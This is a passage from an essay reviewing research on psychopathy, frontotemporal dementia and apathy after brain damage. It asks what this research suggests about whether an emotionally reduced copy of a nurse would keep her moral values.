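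Pooling studies reduces the first problem. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 27 samples with 4,376 participants. They counted utilitarian verdicts and less mature moral reasoning as atypical, and found a correlation of 0.14 between psychopathy and atypical answers. The correlation was 0.16 for dilemmas and 0.10 for reasoning, though the result for reasoning was not statistically significant. A correlation of 0.14 is weak. If we divided people at the median psychopathy score, about 54% of the more psychopathic half would give answers more atypical than the median, compared with 46% of the other half.

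Even that estimate may be too high. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Results also varied widely between studies. In a 1977 study that Marshall and colleagues mention, psychopathic people scored higher on moral reasoning than the other participants.

The average also comes mostly from ordinary people. Going by the samples that Marshall and colleagues list, fewer than one participant in ten came from a prison or a psychiatric or forensic hospital. The rest were students and members of the public, many of whom filled in a questionnaire about their own personality. A student with a fairly high score may still have plenty of guilt and empathy, in which case her normal verdicts are weak evidence about judgment without emotion.

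### What an average can hide

A small correlation could mean that psychopathy barely affects moral judgment, or that the measures miss the effect. *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a study of criminal offenders, provides some support for the second possibility. It found no meaningful link between total psychopathy scores and moral decisions, but the separate components of psychopathy predicted opposite decisions, so their effects would cancel out in a total score.

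Traditional dilemmas may also miss a deficit in moral judgment. A 2020 review by Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues found no consistent evidence of such a deficit, but according to a paper quoted by the blog Ethical Psychology (2022), the review considered only traditional dilemma studies, while studies using the CNI model show that people with more psychopathic traits conform substantially less to moral norms.

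Gawronski and Ng describe a study that used the same model to ask whether people with psychopathic traits misunderstand society's norms or simply don't share them. American online workers judged either whether they personally found an act acceptable or whether society would. If psychopathic traits affected only personal standards, they should not have affected judgments about society. The results suggested that both explanations were partly right. This complicates the common claim that psychopaths know right from wrong, though the participants were not diagnosed offenders.

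Dilemmas about death may also omit the wrongs most relevant here. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that people can answer standard dilemmas using abstract principles, without needing to respond to a victim's distress. When the researchers asked separately about frightening people and physically hurting them, psychopathic traits did affect judgments about causing fear. A copy of the nurse with the same weakness in judging acts that cause fear might handle the trolley problem well but see little wrong with scaring a patient into taking his pills.

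So people high in psychopathy seem to keep most ordinary moral knowledge, and their verdicts seem to differ in ways the usual tests measure badly. The difference in their behavior should be much larger. *Psychopathy and dangerousness*, a meta-analysis, concludes that psychopathy is one of the strongest predictors of dangerousness among psychological disorders. Larsen (2025), in *Psychopathy Unmasked*, replies that people with the diagnosis are not meaningfully more violent than other offenders. Both could be right, since other offenders are a more violent comparison group than the public. The prediction is also partly circular, because the Hare checklist counts criminal history, which predicts future crime in anyone.

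### Being able to empathise and being inclined to

Someone who doesn't care about other people could be unable to feel for them, or could be able to but usually not bother. In 2013, Harma Meffert and colleagues tried to distinguish the two by scanning the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men. The participants watched clips of one hand stroking, hitting or pushing away another. Later the experimenters did similar things to the participants' own hands to find out which brain regions responded to being touched this way.

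When the offenders simply watched the clips, those regions responded less than they did in the other men. The researchers then asked everyone to try to feel what the people in the clips were feeling, and the difference shrank considerably. The offenders seem to have been fairly capable of an empathic response but rarely produced one spontaneously. The skin responses of patients with vmPFC damage similarly returned when the patients described disturbing pictures aloud.

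A brain response is not the same as sympathy, since a torturer might also find it useful to sense exactly what hurts. But the distinction between ability and inclination affects how anyone should test a copy. If testers ask the nurse's copy to imagine how the father would feel in a care home, they may get a kind and perceptive answer. The daughter might ask only about fees, so the test should include questions that don't mention anyone's feelings, to see whether the copy brings them up.

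Larsen claims, more radically, that people diagnosed with psychopathy don't reliably lack empathy at all. If so, their fairly normal moral judgments can't show that judgment survives without emotion, as rationalists argue, because the emotion may never have been missing. For the same reason, sentimentalists can't cite them as people whose lack of feeling ruined their judgment. Cima's group is better evidence than a group selected by checklist alone because its members also had a flat cortisol response, but cortisol measures stress, not concern for others.

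### Must a moral judgment motivate?

An older philosophical dispute lies behind the phrase "know but don't care". Motivational internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something must be at least slightly motivated to do it, even if laziness or temptation stops them. Externalists think a person could make that judgment and have no motivation to act on it. On this view, most people are moved by their moral judgments because they also happen to want to do what is right.

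The philosopher Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that patients with adult-onset vmPFC damage are real examples of what internalists call impossible. Her argument has three steps:

1. The patients make sincere moral judgments. They learned moral language normally, and they still use it and reason with it correctly.
2. They are not motivated by these judgments, as their conduct and their missing skin responses indicate.
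3. So a sincere moral judgment doesn't have to motivate.

The first step is the reason she chose these patients over psychopaths. An internalist can say that a psychopath has never understood what "wrong" means and only repeats the word, as a person blind from birth might call tomatoes red. It is much harder to make that claim about a man who fully understood the word until his operation.

Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine replied in 2008 that the evidence concerns the wrong judgments. Internalism is about what a person thinks they ought to do in their current situation. EVR was judging what a fictional husband or psychiatrist should do, and nobody expects such judgments to move anyone to act. To refute internalism, a patient would have to conclude "I ought to do this now" and feel nothing. Kennett and Fine doubted that anyone had shown this, since the patients' trouble with real-life decisions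 might stop them from reaching that conclusion.

This is a strong reply. EVR's failures were mostly imprudent rather than immoral, and Anderson's team found the same general pattern in more than 25 patients with adult-onset damage. The second step also relies heavily on skin conductance responses, which measure arousal and can be absent in someone who is motivated. Lockwood's patients were far from unmotivated, since they usually made the effort once they had agreed to work for a stranger.

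Kennett and Fine's argument about psychopaths is weaker. They denied that psychopaths make genuine moral judgments, partly because of Blair's finding about moral and conventional rules, which the larger test by Aharoni and colleagues has since undermined. If psychopaths understand moral wrongness but are indifferent to it, they are the counterexample that Roskies looked for elsewhere. It is not known whether they are wholly indifferent.

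Michael Cholbi attacked the first step instead, arguing in 2006 that we work out what people believe from what they do as well as what they say. If a man insists that the ice is thin and then walks out onto it, his words alone don't establish that he believes it. When a patient's behaviour doesn't match his moral statements, Cholbi thinks there is too little evidence to say that the patient holds the moral belief.

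Cholbi is right that words aren't enough to show moral belief, and this is even more true of a copy that has learned to produce the nurse's words. But if internalists define "moral belief" so that only a person who is motivated can have one, then no patient, however indifferent, could count as evidence against their view. An internalist could instead claim only that moral judgments motivate people who are thinking rationally. Roskies objected that this version says very little unless "rational" means something other than "motivated by one's moral judgments".

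Researchers could make progress on this without settling the definition by asking patients what they themselves ought to do about a real request for help, waiting, and then giving them an easy chance to do it. Lockwood's task comes close, but agreeing to squeeze a handle for credits isn't the same as judging that one ought to.

A version of this dispute would arise for the daughter if the nurse's copy told her that somebody should ring her uncle and then never rang him. If the externalists are right, the copy's judgment could be sound and it could lack only the motivation to act, so she could take its advice and ring him herself. If the internalists are right and the copy feels no motivation at all, it has produced a sentence the nurse would have said without making her judgment. The daughter would then have less reason to trust what it says next about a subject the nurse never discussed.

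## Frontotemporal dementia and the judgment of relatives

People who develop the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia lose much of their empathy and social feeling as adults, when their relatives may have known them for decades. The relatives can compare the patient with the person they remember, which the families of patients injured as babies could not do. They are in a similar position to the daughter, and researchers have asked hundreds of such families whether the patient still seems like the same person.

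### The illness

Frontotemporal dementia is a group of progressive diseases that destroy tissue in the frontal and temporal lobes. The behavioural variant is the most common form and usually begins before age 65. *Mapping the clinical correlates of brain hypoperfusion in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* (2026) lists six core features: disinhibition, apathy, loss of empathy, compulsive behaviour, changes in eating, and trouble with planning and self-control. Doctors look for at least three in someone who is getting worse. Memory stays relatively good at first.

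People with Alzheimer's disease are a useful comparison group for people with frontotemporal dementia. They are also ill and increasingly dependent on their families, but their memory usually fails early and their emotion holds up better.

### Breaking the law

Liljegren, Landqvist Waldö and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Neuropathologically Confirmed Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, searched the medical records of 220 Swedish patients whose diagnoses pathologists had confirmed after death. They found criminal behaviour in 42% of the 119 people with frontotemporal dementia and 15% of the 101 with Alzheimer's. The frontotemporal group had much higher rates of traffic offences (18% against 2%) and theft (13% against 2%). Of the patients who broke the law, 82% of those with frontotemporal dementia did so more than once, compared with 53% of those with Alzheimer's.

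The researchers knew each patient's diagnosis as they read, so they may have looked harder for crimes in one group. But other studies have found a similar difference. Schroeter, Žuvela and Szabo (2025), in *Criminal minds in dementia*, combined 14 studies and found that the average rate of criminal behaviour was 53% in the behavioural variant and 12% in Alzheimer's. These rates count offences rather than convictions. Most of the offences were minor, and the definition included urinating in public.

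In Finnish police records, people with frontotemporal dementia committed more crimes than the general population in the four years before their diagnosis, but not afterwards. Families probably supervise patients more closely once they know about the illness, so the drop in crime doesn't mean that the patients' values recovered.

When asked, several of the Swedish patients could say that their behavior was inappropriate, but they made excuses and carried on. Like the boy B.W., they would pass at least part of the knowledge test but fail the test of action.

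### Moral knowledge and moral verdicts

Mendez, Anderson and Shapira (2005), in *An Investigation of Moral Judgement in Frontotemporal Dementia*, tested 26 people with the frontal form of frontotemporal dementia, 26 with Alzheimer's and 26 healthy people. Participants first rated 24 everyday acts, such as selling someone a defective car or taking the largest piece of a pie, from "not wrong" to "severely wrong". The groups' average totals were 62, 66 and 64, respectively, and did not differ significantly. Mendez and colleagues concluded that the patients' moral knowledge was intact. But the totals show only that the patients weren't more lenient overall, because someone who rated taking the pie as severely wrong and selling the car as not wrong could still reach a normal total.

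Participants then judged the two trolley cases, after repeating each story in their own words to show that they had followed it.

| | Would flip the switch | Would push the man |
|---|---|---|
| Frontotemporal dementia | 21 of 26 | 15 of 26 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 23 of 26 | 6 of 26 |
| Healthy | 26 of 26 | 5 of 26 |

The people with frontotemporal dementia who would push the man explained that this saved more lives, and nobody in their group expressed discomfort about either decision. Fifteen of the 26 would push him, which is close to what guessing would produce, but guessing wouldn't explain their answers about the switch or the reasons they gave. Greater concern for the number of lives saved wouldn't by itself explain their answers either, because five of them refused to flip the switch and no healthy person refused.

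Later work mostly supports the change in verdicts. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases* (Capitani, Lozzi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 studies, 12 of which included patients with the behavioural variant. These patients tended to give more utilitarian verdicts. They also excused failed attempts at harm, as people with focal vmPFC damage do, and judged accidents more harshly than healthy people did.

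Frontotemporal dementia may change moral judgments that focal vmPFC damage does not. *Moral processing deficit in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* (2017) reports that patients gave more utilitarian answers to low-conflict personal dilemmas, such as the one about the bleeding hiker. Koenigs's patients, who had vmPFC damage, rejected every harm of that kind. If the nurse's copy resembled the dementia patients, even easy questions might reveal the fault.

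In one study in Capitani's review, patients with behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia made normal moral decisions but felt abnormally about them, which a test of decisions alone would not have detected. After making difficult moral choices, 61.5% of the 26 patients said they felt "extremely good".

For *Moral reasoning through the eyes of persons with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* (2023), Antoniou, Hausermann and colleagues interviewed seven patients and seven healthy people at length about their feelings. The two groups gave about equally utilitarian answers. The patients mentioned joy ten times and guilt once, while the healthy people mentioned joy twice and guilt five times. Patients named kindness as a value they tried to live by, and most said they would not break rules. Antoniou and colleagues concluded that the patients' utilitarian answers came from positive feeling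 and a wish to help, rather than from coldness or antisocial motives.

This is a reason not to treat the patients as if they had acquired psychopathy. *Socioemotional dysfunction and the greater good* (Antoniou, Callahan and colleagues, 2024) similarly describes a patient with blunted social emotions whose utilitarian choices included giving up his own good, or that of people close to him, for the general welfare. But seven interviews can't establish what usually motivates patients, and nobody checked the stated values against the patients' conduct. The patients also gave inadequate explanations 30 times, even when the interviewer pressed them, compared with three for the healthy group.

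### Shocks for money

Phan, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy*, measured how much patients minded causing pain. They asked 23 people with the behavioural variant and 20 with Alzheimer's to choose between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer. The participant always got the money, but the shocks were sometimes for the participant and sometimes for another person. The difference in value between the two options was

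ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

where Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks and κ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on harm. Suppose an offer adds $10 and ten shocks. Someone with κ = 0.6 values it at 4 − 6 = −2 and refuses. Someone with κ = 0.3 values it at 7 − 3 = 4 and accepts.

After adjustment for age, sex and general cognitive ability, κ was about 0.33 lower in the behavioural variant than in Alzheimer's when another person would get the shocks, and lower by nearly the same amount when the patients themselves would. Lockwood's patients had shown a loss only towards other people, whereas Phan's seem to have lost some of their aversion to harm in general, or to have become more drawn to money. The formula cannot separate these two explanations, because κ measures aversion to harm relative to desire for money.

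Across both groups, the relatives of people who were less bothered by harming others reported more rule-breaking in daily life, but not more aggression. The experiment's main weakness is that nobody received shocks and the patients knew it. It also had no healthy comparison group.

### Disinhibition, language and spreading damage

A patient might steal because he no longer minds hurting the shopkeeper, or because he minds and can't stop himself. *Assessing criminal responsibility and recidivism risk* (2024), a case report, favours the second explanation because patients may understand what they are doing and sometimes admit that it was wrong. But someone who cared and couldn't stop should feel remorse afterwards, and Capitani and colleagues describe severe deficits in such emotions. Both explanations are probably partly right. *Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia and Social and Criminal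 Transgressions* (2022) attributes the offences to overlapping problems with thinking, social emotion and moral reasoning.

Poor self-control is a less convincing explanation of the verdicts. Mendez's patients had unlimited time to answer. Those who would push the man did no worse on the cognitive tests than those who wouldn't, although the group was too small to rule out a modest difference. In Phan's experiment, aversion to harm was unrelated to a score for attention, working memory and reasoning, though that score didn't directly measure impulse control.

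Language is another possible confound because moral tests rely on words. Mendez's patients understood spoken language about as well as the Alzheimer's group, which makes simple misunderstanding unlikely. Losing the meanings of words may still affect conduct. Schroeter and colleagues found an average rate of criminal behaviour of 35% in the form of frontotemporal dementia that mainly destroys knowledge of word meanings. This doesn't show that language loss causes crime, since that form can also damage brain regions involved in empathy.

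The damage also keeps spreading. It affects the vmPFC, the amygdala, the front of the temporal lobes, and the anterior insula, which helps people sense the state of their own bodies. A patient who can explain a rule this year may not understand it in three years. Reducing one part of a copy's emotion need not cause progressive damage, so the later stages of the illness are a poor guide to what would happen to the copy.

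### Does the patient still seem like the same person?

In *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) surveyed 248 relatives of patients, mostly spouses, recruited through online support groups. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, 114 had Alzheimer's and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly destroys muscle control. Most of the relatives saw the patient every day, and they had first noticed symptoms an average of eight years earlier.

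The relatives rated how much the patient had changed on 64 traits. Strohminger and Nichols analysed the 15 most closely tied to morality, such as honesty, loyalty and compassion, and the 15 least closely tied, such as humour, curiosity and creativity. The relatives also rated symptoms such as memory loss and answered four questions about identity. The table gives average answers to three of the identity questions and to a question about daily life.

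| | ALS | Alzheimer's | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still the same person underneath (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| Seems like a stranger (1 to 4) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
| Changes are deep, not superficial (0 to 100) | 54 | 75 | 81 |
| Illness impairs daily life (1 to 5) | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

When the four identity questions were combined, frontotemporal dementia disrupted identity more than ALS by 1.54 standard deviations and more than Alzheimer's by 0.45. Alzheimer's disrupted it more than ALS by 1.05. General disability can't explain these differences, because the three illnesses impaired daily life about equally. Even so, relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia rated them, on average, near the middle of the "same person" scale.

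Strohminger and Nichols then estimated how much each change contributed to identity change, holding the others constant. Moral change had a standardised coefficient of 0.73, so a patient one standard deviation higher in moral change would score 0.73 standard deviations higher in identity change. Language loss had a small effect (0.15). Memory loss (−0.03), depression (0.03) and change in the non-moral traits (−0.005) had no detectable effect.

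The finding about memory is less secure within the Alzheimer's group, where the coefficient was a little over 0.5 for moral change and 0.28 for memory loss. The coefficient for memory loss was not statistically significant, but with 114 patients it is too large to dismiss. Moral change probably matters more to relatives than memory loss does, but it is premature to conclude that memory loss doesn't matter.

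The survey also doesn't show whether relatives were reacting to lost feeling or to its consequences. Among people with Alzheimer's, blunted emotion had almost no effect (0.02) on perceived identity after accounting for moral change. That suggests a copy could feel less and still seem like the nurse if it stayed honest and kind. But in frontotemporal dementia, blunted emotion correlated so strongly with moral symptoms that Strohminger and Nichols had to leave it out of the model. Their measure of moral symptoms in that group also included apathy and reduced empathy, which are themselves partly losses of emotion.

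All of this comes from one survey, taken at one time, in which the same relative gave both the trait and identity ratings. A wife who feels that she has lost her husband may remember him as more honest than he was. Strohminger and Nichols found that moral change was linked to a worse relationship, and that perceived identity change accounted for the link. The estimates were weaker when they tested the reverse order, in which the damaged relationship changed how relatives saw the patient's identity, but a survey taken once cannot show which change came first.

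The survey is some of the best evidence available for the endorsement test about what families notice. A copy with all of the nurse's memories could still seem like a stranger to her daughter if it had become callous. But recognising someone is different from accepting their decisions. The daughter might think "that's Mum all over" about advice her mother would have regretted, so an endorsement test should ask about particular decisions as well as the copy as a whole.

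### When the patient sees no change

People with the behavioural variant often lack insight into their illness. *Psychological and Cognitive Markers of Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia* reports that they tend to overestimate their empathy, emotional control and ability to manage daily life, and may describe their current personality inaccurately. Phan and colleagues therefore gave their questionnaires about empathy and psychopathic traits to relatives instead of patients.

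A patient may therefore say that he is as considerate as ever while his wife says that he has become a different man. Neither his sincerity nor his satisfaction with his decisions shows that he is right, because the illness has damaged his ability to notice the change. The nurse's copy could have the same problem. If guilt helped her notice her mistakes, a copy without guilt might approve of nearly everything it did.

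### The earlier self or the present one

Even an accurate report from the patient would not settle whose values should count. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, uses the example of Ms Bell, a woman with dementia who happily gives family heirlooms to her neighbours. Keeping them in the family used to mean a great deal to her. When her daughter reminds her of this, she makes a joke and changes the subject.

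The best argument for the earlier self is that Ms Bell never reconsidered. People who change their minds can usually say what they used to care about and why they no longer do, but she has lost the value without rethinking it. Franklin-Hall argues that if someone can no longer understand and reflect on an old value, it remains their last authentic verdict. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin adds that living by one's own convictions has worth. He would be guided by a person's former convictions once they can no longer form a view of their life as a whole.

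The case for the present self starts from the fact that Ms Bell is the one who has to live with the decision. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser holds that privacy or dignity cannot matter to the welfare of a patient who can no longer care about it. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska points out that many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's still value things, and thinks we should treat them like anyone else whose values have changed. We don't hold a healthy woman of sixty to what she wanted at twenty. In *Still There*, Carter argues that people with dementia can change their values authentically because they can still feel at home with a value or alienated from it.

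These arguments are strongest for patients whose emotions still work. Carter relies on the claim that people with dementia mostly experience a full range of emotional states, and Jaworska's later work bases a person's authority on the capacity to care, which she describes as a sustained pattern of emotional involvement. The behavioural variant damages much of this emotional capacity. If a patient becomes indifferent to his children because he has lost the capacity to care about them, there is less reason to treat his indifference as his own considered view than there is to treat Ms Bell's pleasure in giving things away as hers.

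Franklin-Hall's test is hard to apply to such a patient. He may remember his old values and state them correctly, but be unable to explain why they were important. The test would be even harder to apply to the nurse's copy, which could produce a moving explanation of why she valued her patients' privacy simply because she had once written one.

The philosophers disagree about what is good for a living patient. Value fidelity is a narrower question, judged by the original person's values, so the nurse's verdict should count for more than the copy's. If the copy had interests of its own, its preferences might matter for how people ought to treat it, but they wouldn't make it a faithful copy.

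When the nurse can't be asked, her daughter is the obvious substitute. The survey suggests that the daughter would be alert to changes in her mother's character, but she also has a stake in the answers. If the care home's fees would reduce her inheritance, she may find it easier to recognise her mother in a copy that recommends keeping her father at home.

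## Apathy after brain damage

Apathy is a core feature of behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia, but it occurs alongside disinhibition, loss of empathy and spreading brain damage. A small stroke deep in the brain can cause severe apathy while leaving memory, movement and most reasoning intact. Such strokes provide better evidence on whether someone can keep their values but lose whatever makes them act.

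### The professor who stopped starting things

*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (2004) describes one such patient, a 60-year-old university professor. He used to start work as early as three in the morning, and he enjoyed gardening, reading and fine food. Within a few weeks he lost interest in nearly everything. A scan showed several tiny strokes on both sides of his brain, mainly in the caudate nucleus. The caudate nucleus is part of the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help select and start actions.

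"I do things just because I ought to, without any liking or enthusiasm," he said. He had to force himself out of bed, and he ate on principle, without appetite. He still did some teaching as a routine and went to board meetings, but never spoke first. In more than seven years of follow-up, he never started a conversation with his neurologist. He sat silent and motionless until the neurologist asked the first question, then answered it briefly and sensibly. When asked what he had been thinking about, he always said it was nothing. He didn't seem sad, bored or anxious.

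The professor's memory was intact and his general intelligence was high. He clearly failed only one test, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which EVR had found easy. In daily life, EVR needed prompting in the mornings but went on to make reckless investments and a hasty marriage, while the professor began nothing new and so made no new mistakes.

Neurologists call this condition auto-activation deficit, or athymhormia. Levy and Dubois (2006), in *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits*, describe it as an inability to start one's own thoughts or actions, although the person can still respond fairly well to outside prompts. They consider it the most severe form of apathy and distinguish it from apathy caused by trouble making plans. Baars (2002), in *Empty mind*, retells several cases from the French neurologists Laplane and Dubois. One man stood for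 45 minutes with his hands on a lawn mower, unable to begin, until his son told him to move. A businessman with brain damage after a wasp sting did almost nothing all day but could play high-level bridge if somebody got him started.

The damage seems to interrupt a circuit that runs from the frontal lobes through the basal ganglia and thalamus and back. One patient had a stroke in the right caudate and became apathetic only years later, after a second stroke damaged the frontal connections on the other side. Another had small strokes in the thalamus. His memory and reasoning recovered over the following year but his apathy did not, so a general slowing of his thinking can't explain the apathy. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (2019) reports that self-started action usually shows no significant recovery in the long run, and that some patients get worse.

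### Whether the feeling goes too

Descriptions of these patients differ on how much they feel. Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* describes a man who dived into his pool, stopped swimming and sank. He knew he was drowning and that a few kicks would save him, but he didn't feel like swimming. He pushed himself to the surface only when he saw his daughter coming to rescue him. Such patients apparently still feel hunger and pain. One young woman felt the sun burning her on a beach but stayed there until she had second-degree burns.

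Other reports suggest that feeling fades too. A 70-year-old teacher called her nephew's death tragic and said it would once have devastated her, but that now it was "really not such a big deal". A retired police officer with damage like the professor's ate food he used to dislike with the same apparent satisfaction as his favourites. He had lost his drive, and he seems to have lost some of his preferences too. In Baars's milder account, patients react appropriately to good or bad news and then quickly return to neutral.

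Interviews are a poor way to settle this, because people who volunteer nothing may have feelings they don't mention. *Disconnecting force from money* (2008) reports an experiment with 13 patients who had auto-activation deficit and damage on both sides of the basal ganglia. In one task, they squeezed a handle as hard as the experimenter told them to. In the other, how much money they won depended on how hard they squeezed. The researchers compared them with 13 people with Parkinson's disease who were not taking medication.

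The two groups followed instructions about equally well, and their skin responded similarly to the sums on offer, so the patients with auto-activation deficit did register at some level that a larger sum was better. But unlike the other group, they did not squeeze harder when more money was at stake.

Damasio attributed the bad choices of patients with vmPFC damage to a missing bodily response. The patients with auto-activation deficit had a bodily response to the money and still didn't act on it, so the response alone isn't enough to produce action. The finding is somewhat limited because the comparison group had Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine and often causes apathy itself, so a response that matches theirs isn't necessarily normal.

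### A patient who improved on a dopamine drug

*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes KD, a man who at 41 had strokes on both sides of the brain in the globus pallidus, which carries much of the output of the basal ganglia. He recovered physically within days, but he went from outgoing to withdrawn. He lost his job and then didn't get round to claiming unemployment benefit. He had been keen on music, but after moving flat he never set up his music system because he "couldn't be bothered". He spent his days at home waiting for his flatmates to come back and cook. He knew he had changed and seemed unconcerned, but he was not depressed.

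The researchers measured his response to money with two eye-movement tasks. In the first, he watched a light turn from red to amber to green, and had to look at a target as soon as it turned green. The reward in pence shrank with every millisecond of delay:

reward = 150 × exp(−t / 100)

where t is the time since green in milliseconds. Looking after 50 milliseconds earned 91p, and after 250 milliseconds only 12p. It takes about 200 milliseconds to launch an eye movement, so anyone who wanted the larger sums had to start before the green light and gamble on when it would come. Looking too early cost 10p.

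In the second task, a target appeared on the left or the right, and only one side paid money. Healthy people look slightly faster towards the side that pays. Looking either way takes the same effort and carries no penalty, so the difference in speed is a fairly direct measure of how much the money matters to the person.

| | Early eye movements | Average reward | Faster towards the paying side by |
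|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy men | 42% | 18p | 13 ms |
| KD before treatment | 8% | 14p | 1 ms |
| KD on levodopa | 33% | 23p | 36 ms |
| KD after four weeks off it | about as few as before treatment | 14p | no significant difference |
| KD on ropinirole | 45% | 27p | 25 ms |

The brain turns levodopa into dopamine, a neuromodulator (a chemical that changes how whole networks of neurons respond). Ropinirole acts on dopamine receptors directly. KD's daily life improved moderately on levodopa and markedly on ropinirole. He talked more spontaneously, took an interest in his surroundings and found a job. His apathy score fell from 8 out of 12 to 4, the top of the normal range.

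KD's preference for the paying side disappeared when he stopped levodopa and returned on ropinirole, so practice alone doesn't explain the change. Six healthy men who repeated the tasks without a drug did not change in this way, and a single dose of levodopa had no significant effect on other healthy volunteers. But KD is only one patient, and he took no placebo for comparison. He also took levodopa first, so some of ropinirole's apparent advantage may come from the order.

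An hour after a single dose, KD was already 27 milliseconds faster towards the side that paid money. One dose is very unlikely to have made a 41-year-old man start valuing money, so whatever made him value it must have survived the brain damage but stopped influencing what he did. A copy whose drive had been turned down might similarly keep the original's values in a form that its operators could restore.

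They would also need to know how much drive to restore. On both drugs, KD responded to the reward more strongly than healthy men typically did, and on ropinirole he earned as much as the best of them by taking more risks. Nobody had tested him before his strokes, so he may have ended up keener on money than he used to be. His return to work and social life is better evidence that the drug brought him closer to his old self.

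### Caring less about the reward or minding the effort more

Apathy is much more common in Parkinson's disease, affecting up to 70% of patients, according to *Reward sensitivity and action in Parkinson's disease patients with and without apathy* (2021). Those with apathy are less willing to make a physical effort for a reward, especially a small one. People with Parkinson's are willing to make more effort for the same reward when they take dopamine medication. *Reward sensitivity deficits modulated by dopamine are associated with apathy* (2016) suggests that the medication may make effort seem less burdensome, make rewards seem larger, or both.

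These explanations are hard to separate. Suppose the earlier formula for pay and effort also has a weight w on the reward, so that a task is worth wR − kE. A person accepts when this is above zero, or when R/E is greater than k/w. If E is 1 and both weights are 1, the person accepts anything over $1. Halving w or doubling k raises the threshold to $2. Either change makes the person refuse $1.50 and accept $5, which is the pattern in Parkinson's disease. To tell the two changes apart, researchers must make assumptions about the noise in people's choices or hold effort constant, as KD's second task did.

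Recent evidence suggests that apathy can have more than one cause. In the 2026 research on older adults, apathy was associated with giving more weight to effort, whereas KD's problem was at least partly with reward. *Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* (2023) reviews evidence that one type of dopamine receptor, D3, is important in motivation and in Parkinsonian apathy. Ropinirole acts mainly on D2 and D3 receptors, which may be why it helped KD more. The difference between the two causes matters for value fidelity. If the nurse's copy minds effort more than she did, making its work easier may be enough to restore her behaviour. If it cares less about the result, it will do the easy tasks, but not for her reasons.

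### Wanting, liking and judging good

"She values her garden" can mean that she is drawn to work in it, that she enjoys it, or that she thinks gardening worthwhile. Neuroscientists distinguish the first two, calling them wanting and liking. A smoker may badly want a cigarette but hardly enjoy it. Judging something worthwhile differs from both, since people can think a dental appointment worthwhile without wanting or liking it.

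The apathy patients could recognize a reason to act without wanting to act. Mr. M judged that he should surface but had no wish to. Skin responses suggested that the patients tested with the handle registered the value of the money, but they did not feel drawn to it. The professor had lost both appetite and enjoyment, yet he still got up and ate because he thought he ought to. His judgment could evidently motivate him a little on its own, though only to continue existing routines. This bears on the dispute over whether moral judgments must motivate.

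Wanting and liking may still fail together because they depend on neighbouring tissue. The 2004 paper on athymhormia cites animal studies in which the lower part of the globus pallidus was essential for a normal pleasure response to sweet tastes. This region is also part of the circuit that turns motives into actions, so one injury there could abolish both wanting and liking.

### Could a Vulcan have values?

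Chalmers imagines a more extreme case in *Sentience and Moral Status*. His "philosophical Vulcans" are conscious beings who perceive, think and act but never feel anything pleasant or unpleasant. The name comes from *Star Trek*, although the Vulcans in the series have feelings and control them. A philosophical Vulcan wouldn't eat good food for enjoyment, but might work for years to advance science or help its neighbours.

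Chalmers thinks that Vulcans, beings without feelings, would have values. They would believe that their goals were important, plan how to achieve them and carry out those plans, as people with desires ordinarily do. He distinguishes desires that rest on feeling, such as wanting a good dinner, from desires that rest on a judgment that something matters. Vulcans would have only the second kind. Kant seems to have doubted that a being could have only the second kind, since he wrote that rational beings without pleasure or displeasure would know everything but not be moved by any of it.

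The professor and Mr. M are weaker evidence against the Vulcan than their resemblance to Kant's beings suggests. If patients could feel hunger or burning skin and still not move, a lack of feeling can't be what stopped them. And if one injury destroys both feeling and drive, losing them together doesn't show that drive depends on feeling. The best evidence against Vulcans would be that everyone who loses feeling also stops acting, but EVR is a partial exception. He felt little about his own ruin and still started a business. Lockwood's patients also still worked as hard as anyone for their own rewards.

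Nobody has found a full human Vulcan either. Smithies stresses in *Affective Consciousness and Moral Status* that real disorders of feeling reduce it without abolishing it. Even the professor may have felt a faint unease that got him out of bed. So these cases don't rule out a Vulcan, but they suggest that in a human brain judgment alone produces very little new action. An engineer designing a mind from scratch could connect its judgments to action in some other way, but someone who copied a human brain and removed the feelings could accidentally disable the connection it already had.

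Smithies has a different objection, about reasons. He uses the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man with an urge to turn on every radio he sees. The man doesn't want to hear anything and sees nothing good about turning them on. Smithies thinks this urge gives him no reason to do it, and that without feeling, all our aims would be like this urge. Chalmers replies that Vulcans do see something good in their aims, because they judge them to be important. Smithies answers that such a judgment can justify an aim only if something else justifies the judgment, and that this chain of justification has to end in feeling. Chalmers thinks it could end in a basic judgment of value, as mathematics may rest on basic intuitions.

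This dispute matters most for a copy of the nurse when the copy faces something new. On Smithies's view, what the nurse felt at patients' bedsides justified her judgment that frightened patients need company, and the copy could inherit that judgment as people inherit a well-founded belief from a teacher. But the copy would have nothing of its own to justify judgments about a kind of distress she had never met.

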